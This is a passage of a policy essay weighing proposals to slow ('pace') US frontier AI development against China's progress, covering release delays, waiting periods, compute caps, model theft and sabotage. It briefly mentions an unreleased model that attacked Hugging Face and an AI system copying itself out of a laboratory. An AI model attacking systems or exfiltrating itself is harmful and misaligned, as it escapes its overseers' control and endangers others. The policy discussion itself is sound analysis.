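- If Chinese laboratories lose a month for every month of delay, the equivalent could arrive as late as 15 months after. ChinaTalk thinks that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without American work to follow, so the true lead probably would not grow beyond that. The gap between releases would be five or six months.

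In both cases the true lead is at least as long as before, but the publicly visible lead has shrunk. A president who followed public test results would conclude that the country was losing the race because of the delay, and might therefore end the delay.

Delaying a model's release would not stop all copying, because researchers would still talk and change jobs, and Chinese laboratories could keep training on the outputs of older models. ChinaTalk notes that agentic coding is particularly exposed to copying, because a company can hide its model's reasoning but not the actions the model takes on a customer's computer. A delay would hide those actions only until the model is released.

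The bigger weakness of delayed release is that it does not slow the growth of capability inside a company. Delay protects the public against misuse of a new model and gives software makers time to repair flaws. But the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so a rule about release would not have prevented the attack. Limits on research compute address the danger from unreleased models more directly, but they use up the lead.

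### Waiting periods

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, proposes a speed limit rather than a pause, which it calls "both infeasible and undesirable." A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the period. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version.

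Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The delay to the later milestone is longer because each generation of models must wait before it can help build the next. By contrast, postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These figures are all medians of wide ranges. Those for the longer period also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

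With a seven-month lead, the United States could slow down by 3.5 to 5 months and still be ahead, even if China did not slow down at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the same view in Part 2 and agrees that the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the lead allowed.

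His colleagues at the AI Futures Project had described the domestic options in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*. It followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country. According to the AI Futures Project, the government could require this of American companies immediately, with hardly any preparation. Lifland now prefers caps on research compute to rules that block a model until its developer has made it safe enough, which is closer to Amodei's approach.

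### American companies race one another

No single company controls the American lead over China. If OpenAI spent seven months on safety while Anthropic did not, it would lose its customers to Anthropic long before a Chinese company caught up. The time a company can spend on safety is limited by its lead over the nearest American rival, which may be only weeks.

Gan's model supports this objection. Its three laboratories have no foreign rival, yet they still move far faster than they would if they chose a pace jointly. Competition for the commercial prize causes most of the extra danger. If only one laboratory adopts the joint pace, the others slow only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less than under a rule for all three. A rule that made every laboratory use 25 per cent of its compute for safety, but let each choose its own speed, would lower the risk from 75 to 54 per cent.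 A common limit on research would lower it to 4 per cent.

The usual reply is that governments could impose such a limit. Amodei asks for government support because some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so it would not be enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown could protect the leading company's position if that company helped write the terms.

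A common rule would only partly solve the domestic problem. In Gan's model, the joint pace is 51 months slower than the race, a delay several times longer than the lead over China. If China kept going, American companies could adopt only a small part of that delay.

### Nothing makes the leader spend its lead

Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing, but none of them could say how large a lead would be enough. If the target is "as large as possible", no lead will ever be large enough for the country to start pacing. Until then, it has a reason to push its own AI forward as fast as it can, including through recursive self-improvement, which is the danger that pacing is meant to reduce. The plan could therefore increase risk now without ever leading to more caution. In some of the pacing models, too, a leader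 that profits from its lead can become less willing to give it up as the lead grows.

Supporters of the plan can answer that the leader should bind itself beforehand, for example through a legally required waiting period that applies whatever the size of the lead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who also wrote the IFP report, propose defining in advance when automated research becomes likely to pose severe risks. Once companies passed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want to extend the lead both to buy time for managing risk and to strengthen the American position in negotiations. But they are not certain that slowing research this way would do more good than harm, so even some of the people who most want to widen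 the lead have not decided whether to use it for safety.

Amodei's second essay offers a partial answer. It proposes specific rules, none of which depends on a larger lead. But it gives no figure for how much of the lead the United States should give up, and a future government could repeal any of the rules as soon as a Chinese model looked close to matching American ones.

### More chips for China, or a stolen model

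A slowdown lasts months or years, and the compute gap could change in that time. If China doubled its compute, the ratio of 3.5 to 1 between laboratories would fall to 1.75 to 1, the same as if two Chinese laboratories pooled their compute. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains why Washington struggles to prevent this. China can restrict exports of the rare earths that American weapons need, and the American AI boom depends on data-centre parts from China. Chinese companies could also rent chips in Southeast Asian countries that Trump had alienated with his trade war. The November rule has since tightened the limits on renting, but its effect is not yet known.

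A leader can respond to new Chinese chips by moving some of its own chips back to research, but only if it slowed down by moving compute rather than by letting its staff or data centres go. To do this, it needs good estimates of its rival's compute throughout the slowdown, not only when it decides to begin.

Theft could erase the capability lead in a day. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can take it by stealing models or research secrets. American laboratories are not on course to stop a determined state from doing so. He sees this as a reason to slow down, because better security takes time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants stronger protection against model theft.

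A thief that took the model would not get the chips, so it could run fewer copies than the United States could and would improve them more slowly. If the leader's research went 1.9 times as fast as the thief's, the leader would rebuild a seven-month lead in about 15 months. But it would not rebuild the lead if it had moved 71 per cent of its research compute to safety. A leader with poor security should therefore spend its first spare months improving it. Some of that work also helps prevent an AI system from copying itself out of the laboratory.

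### Sabotage and gambles

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any state would sabotage a rival's AI programme to prevent it from gaining decisive superiority, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

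If they are right, a wider lead could cause the danger it was supposed to reduce. Players in the Intelligence Rising wargames attacked a leader who seemed close to finishing. A laggard might also gamble on an unsafe system if it expected to lose by waiting.

This objection applies much more to widening the lead than to spending it. A leader that slows down lets its rival come closer, which makes an attack less urgent. Amodei's plan would both widen the lead and spend it, so its parts partly work against each other. Pacing reassures Beijing, while tighter chip controls and the aim of the largest possible lead alarm it. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger. A Chinese planner can see the chip controls but not the pacing, and would know that an American laboratory could move its chips back to research within days.

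Better verification would help with that. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and prepare ways to check compliance. If China could confirm that some American compute was being used for safety work, it would have less reason to fear the rest. The sabotage argument is also open to doubt. There are many data centres, the important files have copies, and an attack on American soil could start a war, so Beijing might prefer almost any other response unless it was sure the American lead would be decisive.

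### The case against any slowdown

Opponents of a slowdown sometimes argue as if each month lost were a month given to China. Leavy (2026) makes this charge in his title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, who concluded from his estimate of the lead that "every month counts".

A better version of the case against slowing down is that nobody knows the size of the lead precisely. Uncertainty in the test scores alone means it could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 months. A five-month slowdown would be safe with a 12-month lead but would give up first place if the lead were only 3 months. That loss might be permanent, because if AI soon speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly grow too large for anyone to close. The last few months before that point would therefore matter more than any others. Rules are also hard to remove once an agency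 exists to enforce them, even if the facts change.

A lead can also be used for defense. 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese model as good as Claude Mythos, Anthropic's first model to raise serious national security concerns, within months of the original. In the meantime, American companies and agencies can use such a model to find and repair weaknesses before a rival can exploit them. If the United States slowed down by five months and China did not, a warning time of six and a half months would shrink to six weeks. An Anthropic paper on two scenarios for 2028 describes the main task for democracies as not squandering the advantage they already have.

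Lifland's estimates also support an argument for this side, though he would not make it himself. If making AI very safe takes many years, the few months that a lead allows may change the risk very little, and the United States would have risked losing first place for almost no gain in safety.

Astral Codex Ten replies that, given the American advantage in compute, safety rules would affect the race too little to decide it, and so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt. China, it says, accepts having models a year or two behind for about a decade and hopes to win instead by making better use of AI in factories, robots and weapons. If that is right, a few months at the frontier matter less than Sacks believes, and the kind of pacing Parrack discusses would not slow the applications at all. Bauschard also considers it unproven that a slightly better model would bring military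 dominance. But the reply assumes that China will not change its plans, and it applies better to modest safety rules than to a year-long slowdown.

The two sides could narrow their disagreement by putting numbers on the choice. Suppose that a slowdown would raise the chance of a Chinese victory by 20 percentage points, and that the United States considers such a victory half as bad as a disaster. The slowdown is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of disaster by more than 10 points. Someone who accepts the 75 per cent in Gan's example will think that reduction easy to achieve, but someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent will reject the slowdown, since even eliminating the risk would not be enough. With a much larger lead, the same slowdown might raise the chance of a Chinese victory by only 4 points. Both could then support it if it lowered the risk of disaster by more than 2 points.
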